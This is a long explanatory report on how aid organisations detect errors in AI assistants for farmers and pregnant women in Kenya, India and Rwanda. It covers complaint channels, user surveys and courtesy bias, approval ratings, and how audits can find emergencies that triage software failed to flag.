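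Official counts capture very little of this. RSH's *Global Evidence Review Summary* (2021), a review of research on sexual exploitation and abuse in aid, cites an estimate that 58,000 women in Liberia had engaged in transactional sex with peacekeepers by 2012. The UN's official reports list 1,367 cases of exploitation and abuse by peacekeepers worldwide between 2003 and 2012. These figures are about peacekeepers, not aid workers, and they measure different things, so dividing one by the other doesn't give a reporting rate. But even if only a tenth of the Liberian women's cases belonged in the official count, there would have been 5,800 in Liberia alone.

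Fear only partly explains this silence. VAWG Helpdesk's *Helpdesk Report 207*, a review of reporting systems, found that people also distrusted agencies, and that some channels did not exist, did not work or seemed biased.

These figures don't apply directly to a chatbot that gets a fertiliser rate wrong, because nobody has committed a crime and software can't retaliate. Fear is probably much weaker in such cases, but it doesn't disappear. The complaint may embarrass the health worker who recommended the app, or the adviser who passed on the answer, and the same organisation may also hand out seed or cash. Some Somali callers told Talk to Loop that they had to promise away a share of their aid to get on a list. Most people who reported such diversion blamed local leaders or gatekeepers. A villager in that position would be unwise to send any complaint through the same leader.

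For most bad answers, users may be deterred less by fear than by a sense that complaining is pointless. In Haiti, Ground Truth Solutions found that people expected no real change from a complaint and did not want to complain to those they saw as part of the problem. It quoted one woman as saying, "The only right we have is to receive." Someone who sees advice as a gift may not feel entitled to object when it is wrong.

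### Recording the complaint and passing it on

In August 2025 a man in South Sudan complained that road building by the aid agency Acted had damaged his maize on one side of the road, and he worried about losing the maize on the other side too. Acted's *Q3 2025 environmental and social risk related complaint register* (2025) shows that the complaint came in through a staff member outside the team that handles complaints. If that person had not passed it on, the register would have had no entry for it.

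Acted's *Q1 2026 environmental and social related complaint register* (2026) has columns for how the complaint arrived, what the person said, how sensitive it was, what staff did and when they replied. In one entry, a Syrian man reported by phone message that workers had left rubbish outside his house. Staff visited the site and met him. Public registers like this let an outsider check whether a complaint led to anything, though they can't show how many complaints staff never wrote down.

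A register for an AI assistant would also need to include the conversation, because an engineer can't tell from "gave bad advice about beans" which step failed.

The complaint then has to reach somebody who can change the assistant, which is a weak point when several parties are involved. A mother might complain about PROMPTS to a nurse at her clinic, who works for the county, not Jacaranda Health. In Ukraine, the organisation that REACH studied could refer requests it couldn't meet, but mostly only to partners in its own consortium. A staff member also acknowledged a gap in tracking whether people were satisfied with how the organisation resolved their requests and complaints.

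Reply rates give a rough idea of how often the last step works. In the Central African Republic, 36% of people who had complained received a response. Talk to Loop's *Somalia & Somaliland* (2026), a snapshot for February, counted 967 pieces of open feedback, of which only 5% received a reply from an organisation. Much of this feedback asked for water, food or shelter, so some of it may have gone unanswered because nobody had aid to give. An organisation can also act on a complaint without replying, but the person who made it would have no way of knowing.

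Staff tend to overestimate how often complaints get a response. In the surveys behind the *Grand Bargain 2019 summary* (2019), staff strongly believed that people who complained would get a response from their organisation, but people who had complained said they rarely heard back.

### Designs for better channels

A voice hotline helps people who can't read or write a complaint, and the Ukrainian and Somali records both show that many people will use one. Talk to Loop received 30,167 calls in the first quarter of 2026, even though it limited calls for part of that time. But a hotline that gets more calls needs more staff, or callers will face another two-hour wait.

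An AI assistant that already takes voice messages could let users complain in the same conversation, so they wouldn't need to find another number. But the speech recogniser that mistranscribed the question would then have to transcribe the complaint. Keeping the recording so that a person can listen to it would avoid some of this trouble.

Many people would rather give feedback face to face. In the Central African Republic, 62% preferred to speak to aid workers in person. GPPi's *Listening to communities in insecure environments* (2016), a study of Afghanistan, Somalia and Syria, found face-to-face channels the most valuable, provided that frontline staff were trained and had formal procedures to follow. In Ukraine, some residents distrusted online forms because scammers had used them to steal money and personal details.

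For very sensitive complaints, the VAWG Helpdesk review suggests safe spaces in clinics or women's centres that people already visit. This makes sense for reporting abuse by an outside aid worker, but mothers who associate PROMPTS with their clinic might speak more freely at a help desk run by a local women's group.

Community meetings could help with the first two steps, which hotlines do little to address. A farmer whose crop has yellow leaves may blame the soil, but five farmers who have the same problem after following the same advice have reason to suspect the assistant. Between July and September 2025, Ground Truth Solutions (2025) and a Chadian research institute held community dialogues and feedback workshops in four provinces of Chad, where they asked people what good aid meant to them. People could discuss an assistant's answers at similar meetings. However, they may not want to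 describe a health problem in front of their neighbours. REACH also warns that relying on local authorities to invite participants can mean hearing from the same groups repeatedly, with too few men and young people.

An outside body could also collect complaints. People are less likely to be honest about aid when the aid provider asks the questions, according to Ground Truth Solutions, so an independent collector should hear more. But it would then have to pass the complaints on to the organisation responsible. Talk to Loop made 104 referrals in the first quarter of 2026, up from 60 in the quarter before, but it can't make another organisation reply. An independent line for AI assistants would have the same problem unless the deploying organisations agreed in advance to answer the complaints it sent them.

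A complaint channel shared between organisations may also help, since a farmer shouldn't need to know which of them caused an error. GPPi found that joint mechanisms were easier to use and that having many formal mechanisms did not by itself improve communication.

The obvious response to people who think complaining is pointless is to tell them what earlier complaints changed. A voice message might tell farmers that the assistant gave the wrong urea rate, that two farmers reported it and that the advice has changed. It would also warn farmers who had not noticed the error, and show everyone that the assistant can be wrong. Ground Truth Solutions argues that people will believe they have a say only when they see someone act on what they said. The argument is persuasive, but it is based on surveys rather than a measured effect.

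The evidence for the other designs similarly shows which channels people prefer and how many people use them, but not how much any design raises the share of errors that lead to a complaint. The formula suggests that combining several modest improvements would increase complaints more than perfecting one. In the illustrative example, raising all five probabilities by half would increase the number of complaints from 9 to 68. Making sure that every user knew of a channel, and changing nothing else, would increase it only to about 22.

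### When more complaints are good news

If complaints rise from 9 to 68 in this way, the assistant has not got worse. A manager who sees only the total might think it has, and a funder who rewards low totals would give the organisation a reason to hide the hotline number.

Counts of sexual abuse by aid workers raise the same difficulty. In a pilot that ran from October 2022 to September 2023, 24 organisations reported 133 incidents against aid recipients and staff, according to Devex's *New data reveals sexual abuse remains a cancer in the aid sector*. CHS Alliance's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) says that the alliance's shared reporting scheme has since tripled to 75 organisations. The number of reported incidents could therefore rise even if abuse became less common.

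The volume of feedback Talk to Loop received in Somalia changed for reasons unrelated to the quality of any single service. It rose by more than 200% during 2025, which Talk to Loop attributes to drought and to funding cuts that had closed other agencies' feedback channels. It then fell in early 2026 because Talk to Loop was overwhelmed and had restricted calls while it caught up.

A deploying organisation can use the timing and content of complaints to judge why they have increased. If complaints rise sharply just after it opens a voice line, and the increase includes old problems as well as new ones, the line is the most likely cause. If they rise sharply after a model update, and mostly concern one crop or one language, the assistant has probably got worse.

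It could also measure the whole sequence directly. Suppose agronomists check a random sample of past conversations and find 200 harmful answers, two of which have entries in the complaint register. Then about 1% of harmful answers lead to a recorded complaint. An estimate based on two complaints is very rough, but repeating the check after a change to the complaint channel would help to show whether users had become more likely to complain or the assistant had begun to make more mistakes.

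## What ratings, surveys and usage figures reveal

Because few users complain unprompted, organisations ask them what they think. An app can ask for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after each answer, and a research firm can phone a sample of users. This saves users from having to find a complaint channel, pay for a call or decide whether the matter is worth raising, but it doesn't help them notice a wrong answer.

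### Phoning FarmerChat's users

The *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025) is an unusually detailed survey. 60 Decibels, a research firm that surveys organisations' customers, phoned 450 farmers in Kenya in July and August 2025. It picked them at random from 7,131 contacts supplied by Digital Green, all of whom had used FarmerChat at least once since January.

The farmers liked FarmerChat. Its net promoter score, a common measure of satisfaction, was 63, compared with an average of 35 for farm advice services in East Africa. The score is the percentage of people who rate their likelihood of recommending a service at 9 or 10 out of 10 (67% here) minus the percentage who rate it at 6 or below (4%). About 90% of the farmers reported no challenges with FarmerChat, compared with an average of 73%.

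The 47 people who described a challenge with FarmerChat mostly mentioned problems that any user could notice. Fourteen had technical problems such as slow loading, nine had trouble with photo recognition and nine found the recommendations unclear. One woman sent a picture of a diseased avocado, and the app replied that it did not cover avocados. Only eight people, fewer than 2% of the sample, mentioned inaccurate information. But 61% of farmers said that most or all of the app's information was new to them, so they had little to check it against.

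In Digital Green's own tests, Singh and colleagues found that standard models gave advice that was too generic and made recommendations with no support in the expert-checked facts. Farmers can detect generic advice. Of the 27 who told 60 Decibels that their answers were incomplete, about a quarter blamed generic recommendations. Farmers may miss an unsupported recommendation, because it can be as specific and confident as the advice these farmers were asking for.

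People new to this kind of service were less likely to report challenges than people who had used something similar. 60 Decibels suggests this is because the experienced users had a point of comparison. Since 83% of the sample were new, inexperience may account for part of the 90%. If a service expanded into villages with no earlier digital advice, the share of its users reporting problems could also fall without any improvement in its answers.

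The wording of the question matters too. Although only 10% reported a challenge, 59% named something when the interviewer asked what FarmerChat could improve. The most common requests were for more detail and simpler language.

The survey's 19% response rate is a bigger worry than its stated margin of error of about 4%, which covers only random sampling error. If 10% of the people who responded had a challenge, but 30% of those who didn't respond did, the true figure would be about 26%. Nobody knows whether the two groups differed that much, but people who gave up on an app have less reason to spend 40 minutes discussing it.

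Respondents were also well educated. Just over half had been to a university or polytechnic, and 1% had no schooling. 60 Decibels concludes that FarmerChat is not reaching the farmers with the lowest literacy. Random sampling can't correct for this, because a random sample represents only the people on the list it was drawn from.

60 Decibels also surveyed more than 800 users of the AIEP assistants, and this sample was somewhat broader. Collis and colleagues report that 30% had a higher degree or diploma, still a higher share than among small farmers generally. The average net promoter score was 60, well above the usual scores for digital farm services in Kenya (26) and Bihar (40). Yet a third of the farmers in this survey said the information was not easy to understand.

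People will evidently recommend a service they only partly understand. The same pattern appears between men and women in the Kenyan survey. Women gave FarmerChat a score of 75 and men 57, but 58% of women found all the information easy to understand, compared with 66% of men. Women were also much more likely to have discovered the app at a training session. The sessions may have taught them to use it better, as 60 Decibels suggests, or the women may have been reluctant to criticise something a trainer had shown them in person.

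### Comparing what farmers did with what they were told

The most useful part of the Kenyan survey relied on records as well as opinions. Digital Green gave 60 Decibels each user's last three questions and FarmerChat's replies. Interviewers, who saw the questions but not the replies, reminded the farmer of a question, asked what the farmer had done as a result, and wrote down the answer. Analysts later compared that answer with FarmerChat's reply.

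Nearly everyone (96%) remembered at least one of the questions, and about two-thirds said they had acted on the reply. Among the 282 farmers whose actions the analysts could compare with FarmerChat's advice, 39% had followed it, 41% had followed it in part and 20% had done something else. FarmerChat had advised one farmer in the last group to build a unit for rearing black soldier flies, but the farmer bought pesticide instead.

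This is much better evidence than asking people whether they took the advice, since memory is unreliable. One farmer asked FarmerChat how many meals a day a dairy cow should have. The reply recommended two or three, with a balance of roughage and concentrates. The farmer reported raising the cows' feed from 50 to 70 kg a day and adding young maize plants, and said milk production had risen. Neither the larger quantity nor the maize appears in the reply 60 Decibels printed. If the cows had fallen ill, the farmer might have blamed FarmerChat for advice it never gave.

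However, the comparison measures only whether farmers followed the advice, not whether the advice was right. A farmer who applied a wrong dose exactly as instructed would count as a complete match.

Another farmer asked how to kill weeds in Napier grass, a cattle feed. FarmerChat suggested a herbicide called 2,4-D and said to follow the manufacturer's instructions for dosage and application. The farmer passed this on to someone else, who sprayed the field, and the weeds died while the grass survived. Both of them would probably call that a good answer. But herbicide labels often set a waiting period before animals may eat treated grass. The printed reply doesn't mention one, so a buyer who can't read the label may not find out about it.

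That case also involved someone a survey of users would not reach. In the month before they were interviewed, 79% of the farmers had shared FarmerChat's advice, and a third of those had shared it with more than ten people.

This exercise would test for errors if agronomists graded the logged replies before anyone compared them with the farmers' actions. If 5% of the 282 replies were wrong and farmers followed wrong advice as often as right advice, about 14 farmers would have received a wrong reply and about 11 would have followed it at least in part. Digital Green would have their phone numbers and could call to warn them.

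### Courtesy bias

People often tell an interviewer what they think the interviewer hopes to hear, which survey researchers call courtesy bias. Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured it in *“Yours is Better!”* (2012) by interviewing 450 men in Bangalore, India, of whom 200 were students at an elite science institute and 250 drove auto-rickshaws.

In the first experiment, an interviewer showed 200 of the men the same music clip on two identical phones. She told them that one phone used a new video player she was working on, and asked for their honest opinion on which clip looked better or whether they looked the same. Her clip was preferred by 103 men and the other by 41, while 56 saw no difference. The preference was strongest when a foreign interviewer spoke to rickshaw drivers through a translator. Of those 50 drivers, 35 chose her clip and seven chose the other.

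The second experiment made one clip worse, with a much lower resolution and half as many frames per second. When the interviewer did not claim either clip as hers, 4 out of 50 drivers preferred the worse one. When a local interviewer said that the worse clip used her player, 18 out of 50 preferred it. When the foreign interviewer said the same, 27 preferred it and 19 chose the better clip. Students were swayed less, but the number who chose the worse clip still rose from 1 to 10 out of 50.

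Many of the men gave careful reasons. One student praised the frame rate of a clip that was identical to the other one. Dell and colleagues think participants often believed what they said. If so, promising them anonymity or asking them to be frank would not help much.

The experiment has limits. All the participants were men, both interviewers were women, and judging a video for a few seconds is unlike judging advice after a harvest. The foreign interviewer differed from the local one in status and needed a translator, and either difference could explain the larger effect. People elsewhere may respond differently to outsiders, and the paper cites research from rural Kenya in which people met them with suspicion.

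Still, an aid agency that asks people about its own assistant is in much the same position as the interviewer who asked about her own video player, and the agency may also be giving those people food. 60 Decibels avoided some of the resulting bias by using its own interviewers, who spoke local languages and had not built FarmerChat. A rating button removes the interviewer, but users may still feel that the organisation is watching.

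Dell and colleagues advise researchers to distance themselves from the product, ask for facts instead of opinions, and check the answers against other data. Asking a farmer "How much urea did you put on, and when?" is better than asking "Was the advice helpful?" because an agronomist can use the answer and the farmer is less able to guess which answer would please the researcher.

### What an approval rating can hide

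Suppose that users call 97% of right answers helpful, and also 90% of wrong ones, because most wrong answers look fine to them. If *w* is the share of answers that are wrong, then

approval = 0.97 × (1 − *w*) + 0.90 × *w* = 0.97 − 0.07*w*

An assistant that gets 20% of its answers wrong has an approval rating of 95.6%, and one that gets 2% wrong has a rating of 96.9%. The second makes a tenth as many errors, but its rating is only 1.3 percentage points higher, and a manager would be pleased with either.

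Collecting more ratings is of limited help. If nothing else has changed, about 3,600 ratings for each version would usually be enough to tell these two assistants apart, and a large service could gather that many in a day. But the worse assistant would overtake the better one if a friendlier tone raised approval of all its answers by a point and a half.

A rating can't be converted into an error rate without knowing how often users approve of right answers and of wrong ones. With the numbers above, an approval rating of 95.6% means that 20% of answers are wrong. If users approved of 96% of right answers instead of 97%, the same rating would mean that fewer than 7% were wrong. ASHABot's poll of its users, in which 95.7% of responses were "helpful", would fit either case.

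Ratings are informative when users can tell right answers from wrong ones. If users called only 30% of wrong answers helpful, approval would be 83.6% for the first assistant and 95.7% for the second, an obvious gap. Users may well notice errors this often when answers are off the subject, in the wrong language or cut off halfway. An organisation can check whether its users notice errors by having experts grade a sample of rated answers and comparing approval of the right ones with approval of the wrong ones.

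Reviewers can also use negative ratings to decide which answers to check first. In the first example, 20% of all answers are wrong, compared with 45% of those marked unhelpful. An agronomist who starts with the answers marked unhelpful will find errors more than twice as fast as one who picks answers at random. Those answers include only a tenth of the errors, though, so the agronomist still needs to check a random sample of the rest.

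### When people stop using an assistant

Users can also show dissatisfaction by no longer using the assistant, as customers do in Hirschman's account. Leaving takes no courage, and the organisation can see it in its own records.

Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026) studied how 20 community health workers, known as ASHAs, counsel women in rural Rajasthan. Nineteen knew about ASHA Saheli, a WhatsApp assistant that uses a large language model to answer their questions, but none had used it in the past month. Several seemed to confuse it with other digital tools, and some were unsure which tool the interviewer meant.

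The sample is tiny and comes from one district, so it can't show how much ASHAs in general use the assistant. But courtesy bias makes the finding more believable, because some of the women appeared to think the researchers were assessing them for the government, which would have given them a reason to claim they used the tool.

In the same sessions, the women tried a prototype chatbot for practising difficult conversations. Of the 16 who finished, 14 commented favourably on how realistic or easy it was. Sehgal and colleagues warn that novelty and a wish to please may explain some of this. The responses are encouraging on their own, but given the older chatbot's record, it seems wise to wait and see who still uses the new one after a few months.

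One of the women blamed her workload, including the many digital reports she has to file, and another said she couldn't afford the data for WhatsApp. None of them blamed wrong answers. The researchers conclude that the assistant's design was probably not the cause. But they did not test the quality of its answers, and someone who finds a tool unhelpful may say she is too busy for it.

The main weakness of usage figures is that a fall in use can have several causes. For *How AI evaluation works in practice*, Fuletra and You (2026) interviewed organisations that build AI services for health, justice and social programmes. They note that a fall in use could mean that the service is awkward, the model is weak, the content is unclear or people expected something else. Farmers may also stop using a service because the planting season is over or because they got what they needed.

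Use can also rise for reasons unrelated to quality. The Center for Global Development's *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation*, which Digital Green's chief executive co-wrote, reports that queries rose by 31% under one deal that gave FarmerChat users free data. Removing a long registration form raised the share of people who finished signing up by 21%. Neither change affected the answers. People who looked at FarmerChat's picture stories had longer sessions, but the article acknowledges that this may reflect confusion.

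Comparisons make usage figures easier to interpret. If Gikuyu speakers stop using an assistant twice as fast as Swahili speakers in the same county and season, the harvest and the price of data are unlikely causes, and someone should listen to the Gikuyu recordings. An organisation could also phone a few dozen people who have stopped, since an ordinary survey is least likely to reach them.

A steady return rate is weaker evidence that the assistant is serving its users well. A farmer who trusts a wrong answer from the assistant has no reason to stop using it, and may come back with more questions.

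### Four levels of evaluation

Software engineers usually use "evaluation" to mean testing the model, while economists tend to mean finding out whether harvests or incomes improved. *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector* (Abrol, Chia and colleagues, 2025) proposed four levels of evaluation, ranging from testing the model to measuring such outcomes. Thirty experts from several fields met that December to refine the framework, and the Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) sets out the result, including the minimum an organisation should do at each level.

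| Level | Question | Failures it can catch | Failures it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Does the system answer well? | Wrong facts and missing warnings, if experts set the standard; misheard questions, if the test uses real recordings | Anything the test questions leave out |
| Product | Do people use it and come back? | Slow, irrelevant or unreadable answers | Fluent wrong answers |
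| User | Do people learn from it and act on it? | Advice that people misunderstand or can't afford to follow | Bad advice that people follow correctly |
| Outcome | Are people better off than they would have been without it? | Harm that nobody noticed, if it is large or common | Rare harm, and which answers caused it |

Most ratings, surveys and usage figures belong to the two middle levels. They are useful for finding out why sound advice doesn't help. An organisation mostly has to rely on the first level to catch wrong facts and missing warnings. At that level, experts write ideal answers to typical questions and compare the system's replies with them.

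The scoring can still hide a problem. Abrol and colleagues describe a pregnant woman who tells a helpline that she is always hot and itchy. The AI reply expresses sympathy, says that this is normal for many women and suggests getting help if it persists. The ideal reply also tells her to seek medical attention if the itching is severe, because severe itching can be a sign of a liver condition that endangers the baby. The AI reply gets 3 out of 5 for completeness, but high marks for empathy and relevance bring its total to 80%. A separate pass-or-fail check for missing warnings would prevent high marks elsewhere from offsetting the omission. The playbook does call for at least one safety measure with a threshold that the system must meet before launch.

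The playbook also sets a minimum of 30 to 50 test questions. A charity with one engineer can manage that many, but they are too few to find uncommon errors reliably. If one answer in 50 is wrong, a test of 50 typical questions has a 36% chance of containing no wrong answers. If one in 200 is wrong, the chance is 78%. At that error rate, FarmerChat's 8 million answers would include 40,000 wrong ones. The playbook presents 30 to 50 questions as a starting point, and the test set should grow as staff find new errors in real conversations.

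At the user level, the minimum is one measure of behaviour, a short set of survey questions, an early warning sign of harm and a check on what happens outside the app. 60 Decibels' comparison of actions with logged advice meets much of this minimum. Pinky Promise, a women's health service that Fuletra and You interviewed, tracks whether patients take their medicine and whether their symptoms go away. Symptoms that persist in people who followed the advice are a better warning of harm than a low rating.

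Organisations don't always work through the levels in order. Fuletra and You found that many start with whatever worries them most. Cliniva, which provides primary care for women, gave users a prototype that worked well enough to see how they reacted, without first testing its answers rigorously. That is a reasonable way to learn whether women want such a service, but their reactions could not have shown whether it was safe.

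Only measuring outcomes can reveal harm that users, staff and test questions have all missed. The usual method is a randomised trial, which offers the assistant to some people and not to others, then compares their harvests or health. Digital Green is running trials of FarmerChat with the International Food Policy Research Institute and the University of Bordeaux. In a survey, about seven in ten Kenyan users said they had acted on its advice. That result helped to justify the cost, though the Center for Global Development's article accepts that such reports can't replace a trial.

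Trials are slow and work best when the assistant stays the same throughout, but most assistants change every few months. Farmers also pass advice to their neighbours, including those in the comparison group, which makes any benefit or harm look smaller than it is. The playbook suggests assigning whole villages instead of individuals to limit this.

*The London Convening*, the Center for Global Development's account of the experts' meeting, points out that an average can also hide people who lose out. If 90% of farmers harvest 5% more because of an assistant and the other 10% harvest 20% less, the average farmer gains 2.5% and the trial is a success. Researchers would find the losers only if they had planned to look at that group separately and recruited enough of its members. For speakers of a minority language, that means deciding to include them before the trial begins.

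## How organisations read conversations and escalate urgent ones

Surveys and trials take months, but a text message about heavy bleeding needs an answer within minutes. An organisation that reads incoming messages can act on an urgent one without waiting for the user to complain or notice that the assistant's reply was wrong. Staff at a large service can't read everything, so software sorts the messages and passes the worrying ones to a nurse, a call centre or a protection officer (an aid worker who watches for abuse, exploitation and similar dangers). Passing a conversation to a person is called escalation.

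### How PROMPTS handles a message

PROMPTS, Jacaranda Health's text-message service for Kenyan mothers, is the best-documented example. When a woman joins, she gives her phone number, her due date and her choice of English or Swahili. She receives advice and reminders and can send questions free of charge. Ochieng’, Hariharan and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the implementation of an SMS-based digital health tool*, surveyed two informal settlements in Nairobi and found that 87% of enrolled women had sent at least one message.

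By September 2026 the service was receiving about 15,000 questions a day, according to NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026). Software first estimates what each message is about and how urgent it is. The version introduced in June 2022, described in *A Continual Pre-training Approach to Tele-Triaging Pregnant Women in Kenya* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), estimated how likely a message was to be about each of 58 topics, such as bleeding or back pain. To judge urgency, it averaged risk scores that experts had assigned to the topics, giving more weight to the more likely ones.

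Averaging risk scores can hide a possible emergency. Suppose back pain has a risk score of 2 and bleeding a score of 10 (both numbers are invented). A message that is 70% likely to be about back pain and 30% likely to be about bleeding then scores 4.4. It would wait behind a message that is certainly about a complaint with a score of 5, although a nurse might well want to first phone the woman who could be bleeding.

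If the 2022 software identified a message's topic with more than 75% confidence, it sent a standard, clinically approved reply, with one version for pregnant women and another for new mothers. It then asked whether the reply had answered the question. A "Yes" closed the case, and any other response, or none, alerted the helpdesk. Treating silence as a warning was wise, since a very sick woman may not text again. But a "Yes" depended on the woman's own judgement, and someone with a dangerous headache might have been satisfied with the standard advice.

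Jacaranda has since moved to newer models. Messages that the software flags as potentially urgent now go into a special queue instead of getting an AI reply, and a nurse can look at the woman's earlier questions and call her. About 7% of messages are flagged, or roughly 1,050 a day. The service employs 18 nurses to cover day and night. If each works five eight-hour shifts a week, about 13 work on any given day, and each has to handle a flagged message every six minutes. The nurses also answer other questions and audit the automated replies.

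According to Penn State, whose researchers helped to build the 2022 software, Jacaranda reported in 2023 that staff phoned women within an hour when their messages were flagged, and that 85% of these women went to hospital. These results are encouraging, but they cover only the women whose messages the software flagged. Javaid Iqbal Sofi, an AI policy researcher, asked NPR whether anyone would catch the mistake, and how quickly, if a woman described something urgent and the system treated it as routine.

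### What the trial of PROMPTS measured

PROMPTS has also been tested in a large randomised trial, which is rare for such a service. *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women* (Vatsa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which recruited 6,139 pregnant women at 40 health facilities in late 2021. The researchers, who included Jacaranda staff, randomly chose half the facilities and invited women there to join PROMPTS. Interviewers phoned the women near the end of pregnancy and again seven to eight weeks after the birth, and at least 90% of eligible women responded each time. About 85% of women from the PROMPTS facilities said they had received pregnancy advice by text, compared with 9% of the others.

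The researchers combined the women's answers into six indices. The table shows the effect on each in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores normally differ from woman to woman.

| Area | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.08 | 0.03 to 0.12 |
| Preparation for birth | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.13 |
| Routine care | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.11 |
| Newborn care | 0.09 | 0.07 to 0.12 |
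| Content of care after birth | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.12 |
| Seeking care for danger signs | 0.04 | −0.01 to 0.08 |

These effects are small but worthwhile for a service that cost 74 cents per woman at the time. For example, the share of women who had the recommended number of check-ups after birth rose from 41% to 48%.

The trial's results were weakest for danger signs, which matter most for escalation. The share of women who sought care for a danger sign after birth rose from 14% to 16%, but the effects for danger signs in pregnancy and in newborns were too small to distinguish from chance, as was the effect on the index as a whole. Jacaranda Health's *Triaging High Volume Code Mixed Maternal Healthcare Queries in Low Resource Settings* (2023) had claimed a much larger effect than the trial found, reporting from the organisation's own tests that PROMPTS users were 3.51 times more likely to seek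 care for danger signs.

The trial also cannot show how often the helpdesk missed an emergency. The researchers asked women whether they had sought care, but did not compare their texts with what happened to them. A woman who texted about bleeding, got a routine reply and stayed at home would look the same in the data as one who never texted. The survey also could not include answers from women who died. At Kenya's estimated rate of 362 maternal deaths per 100,000 births, about 22 of the women in the trial would have died, far too few to compare deaths between the two groups. Vatsa and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was too small to detect effects on deaths.

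The trial also tested the advice, reminders and helpdesk as a package, so it can't isolate the effect of the helpdesk. The last interviews took place in August 2022, so the women used an older system than the one in use today.

### The emergencies nobody flagged

The software leaves about 13,950 of the 15,000 daily questions unflagged. None of the published accounts above gives the share of these that are urgent, but if it were 0.5%, about 70 urgent messages would go unflagged every day.

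A nurse could look for them by reading a random sample. The chance that a sample of *n* messages contains no missed emergency is

(1 − 0.005)ⁿ

which gives the following results.

| Unflagged messages read | Chance of finding no missed emergency | Average number found |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 37% | 1 |
| 600 | 5% | 3 |
| 1,400 | 0.1% | 7 |

A nurse who read 200 messages a day would therefore find nothing wrong on more than one day in three, even though about 70 women had been missed. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the nurse would need to read about 600 messages, which would take ten hours at a minute each.

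The sample can cover several days. Reading 200 messages a day for a week gives a sample of 1,400, which would almost certainly reveal the problem if the miss rate stayed steady. But the audit would still find only about one of each day's 70 missed emergencies, so Jacaranda could use it to learn that the software needs fixing but couldn't rely on it to protect the women who text.

A precise estimate takes even more reading. If a sample of 600 contained three missed emergencies, the true number could plausibly be between about 14 and 200 a day. Reviewers make mistakes too. If a nurse wrongly classed 1% of routine messages as urgent, the same sample would produce about six false alarms alongside the three real emergencies, so a second clinician would need to check the messages marked urgent.

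Jacaranda could not avoid this work by reading the flagged messages more carefully, because that reveals false alarms but not the emergencies the software missed. Suppose nurses find that 800 of the day's 1,050 flagged messages are urgent. If the software missed another 70, it caught 92% of all emergencies. If it missed another 800, it caught half. The nurses would see the same 1,050 messages in both cases.

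Published accuracy scores don't show how often the software misses urgent messages either. Zhang and colleagues report an overall recall of 0.775, which means that the 2022 software chose the right topic for about 78% of test messages. Many of those topics were routine, so the score could be high even if the software did badly on the dangerous ones. They also report that 78% of the messages the software labelled as bleeding really were about bleeding, but this doesn't show how many messages about bleeding it missed.

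Reviewers can use the software's risk scores, like negative ratings, to decide where to look first. Suppose that half of the 70 urgent messages are among the tenth of unflagged messages with the highest risk scores. About 2.5% of that group would then be urgent, and reading 120 of them would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. Reviewers would still need the random sample to find emergencies that the software had given low risk scores.

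Hospital staff could also ask women who arrive with heavy bleeding or seizures whether they had texted PROMPTS in the previous two days, then look up the replies. Every woman they asked would have had a real emergency, so this would take far less reading than a random sample. But it would miss women who never reached a hospital, who may have received the worst advice.

### A measured miss rate in India

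The accounts of PROMPTS don't include a test of the software that flags emergencies, but Noora Health, an Indian nonprofit, has published one. Its nurses answer more than 50,000 medical questions a month on WhatsApp, mostly about pregnancy and newborns, and software tells them which messages are emergencies. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) tested this software on 427 real messages, 147 of which clinicians had judged to be emergencies.

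Noora's original software gave a language model a list of danger signs and asked it to decide whether a case was an emergency. It caught 83 of 147 emergencies (56.5%). In the new version, a language model only identifies the symptoms and the patient's circumstances, and fixed rules written by clinicians determine the answer from those. The new version caught 119 (81%), but false alarms rose from about 44 to 73.

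The original software had passed an earlier test and gone into service. The number of false alarms troubled Noora's staff, although the software also missed more than two in five emergencies in the later test. Staff easily notice false alarms because each one takes up a nurse's time.

Missed emergencies are less dangerous at Noora than at PROMPTS, because Noora's software doesn't reply to patients. A nurse still reads the message, but later than she should, whereas a woman who texts PROMPTS may get only an automated answer. Noora's results don't transfer directly to PROMPTS, since the services use different software and receive different questions. But if PROMPTS also caught 81% of emergencies, and 800 of its flagged messages were truly urgent, it would miss about 190 a day, so the assumed figure of 70 is not pessimistic.

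Some of the new software's errors show that fixed rules can miss serious cases. A pregnant woman reported a blood pressure of 167. The software recognised severe hypertension but raised no alarm, because the rule applied only to women already enrolled as high-risk. Another woman was nine months pregnant and past the date of her planned operation, but the list of symptoms had no entry for an overdue pregnancy.

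After the replacement went live in June 2026, it flagged 18.7% of 152,421 messages. Nurses marked 17.8% of these alerts as false alarms, whereas clinicians had judged 38% of the alerts in the test false. The nurses did not report more missed emergencies than before. Live messages may be easier to sort, but nurses in a hurry may also leave some wrong labels uncorrected, in which case their reports of missed emergencies would be incomplete too. Jagga and colleagues are setting up a check on the nurses' corrections. The clinicians who labelled Noora's messages also disagreed about 17% of them, so any count of emergencies depends partly on who labels the messages.

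An organisation can miss fewer urgent messages by telling the software to treat doubtful cases as urgent. *Script Gap* (2025), a study of maternal health messages in India, instructed its models, "When in doubt between Emergency and Insufficient Information, prefer Emergency." This approach gives nurses more work. If PROMPTS flagged messages as often as Noora does, its 18 nurses would receive about 2,800 alerts a day instead of 1,050.

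### GiveDirectly's chatbot in Rwanda

GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to people in extreme poverty, has tried a far less restricted assistant in rural Rwanda. Along with one-off payments of about $1,000, it offered recipients a WhatsApp chatbot that ran on ChatGPT and took questions on any subject. Between November 2025 and April 2026, 832 people sent about 21,000 messages, or roughly 25 each, according to GiveDirectly's *The robots work at night* (2026). The total includes voice notes, photos and menu taps.

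People asked how to spend the money, as GiveDirectly had expected, but they also asked about their marriages, sick children and how many neighbours they should be wary of. This variety makes urgent messages harder to find, because nobody can list everything a person might confide to a chatbot in the way that clinicians can list the danger signs in pregnancy.

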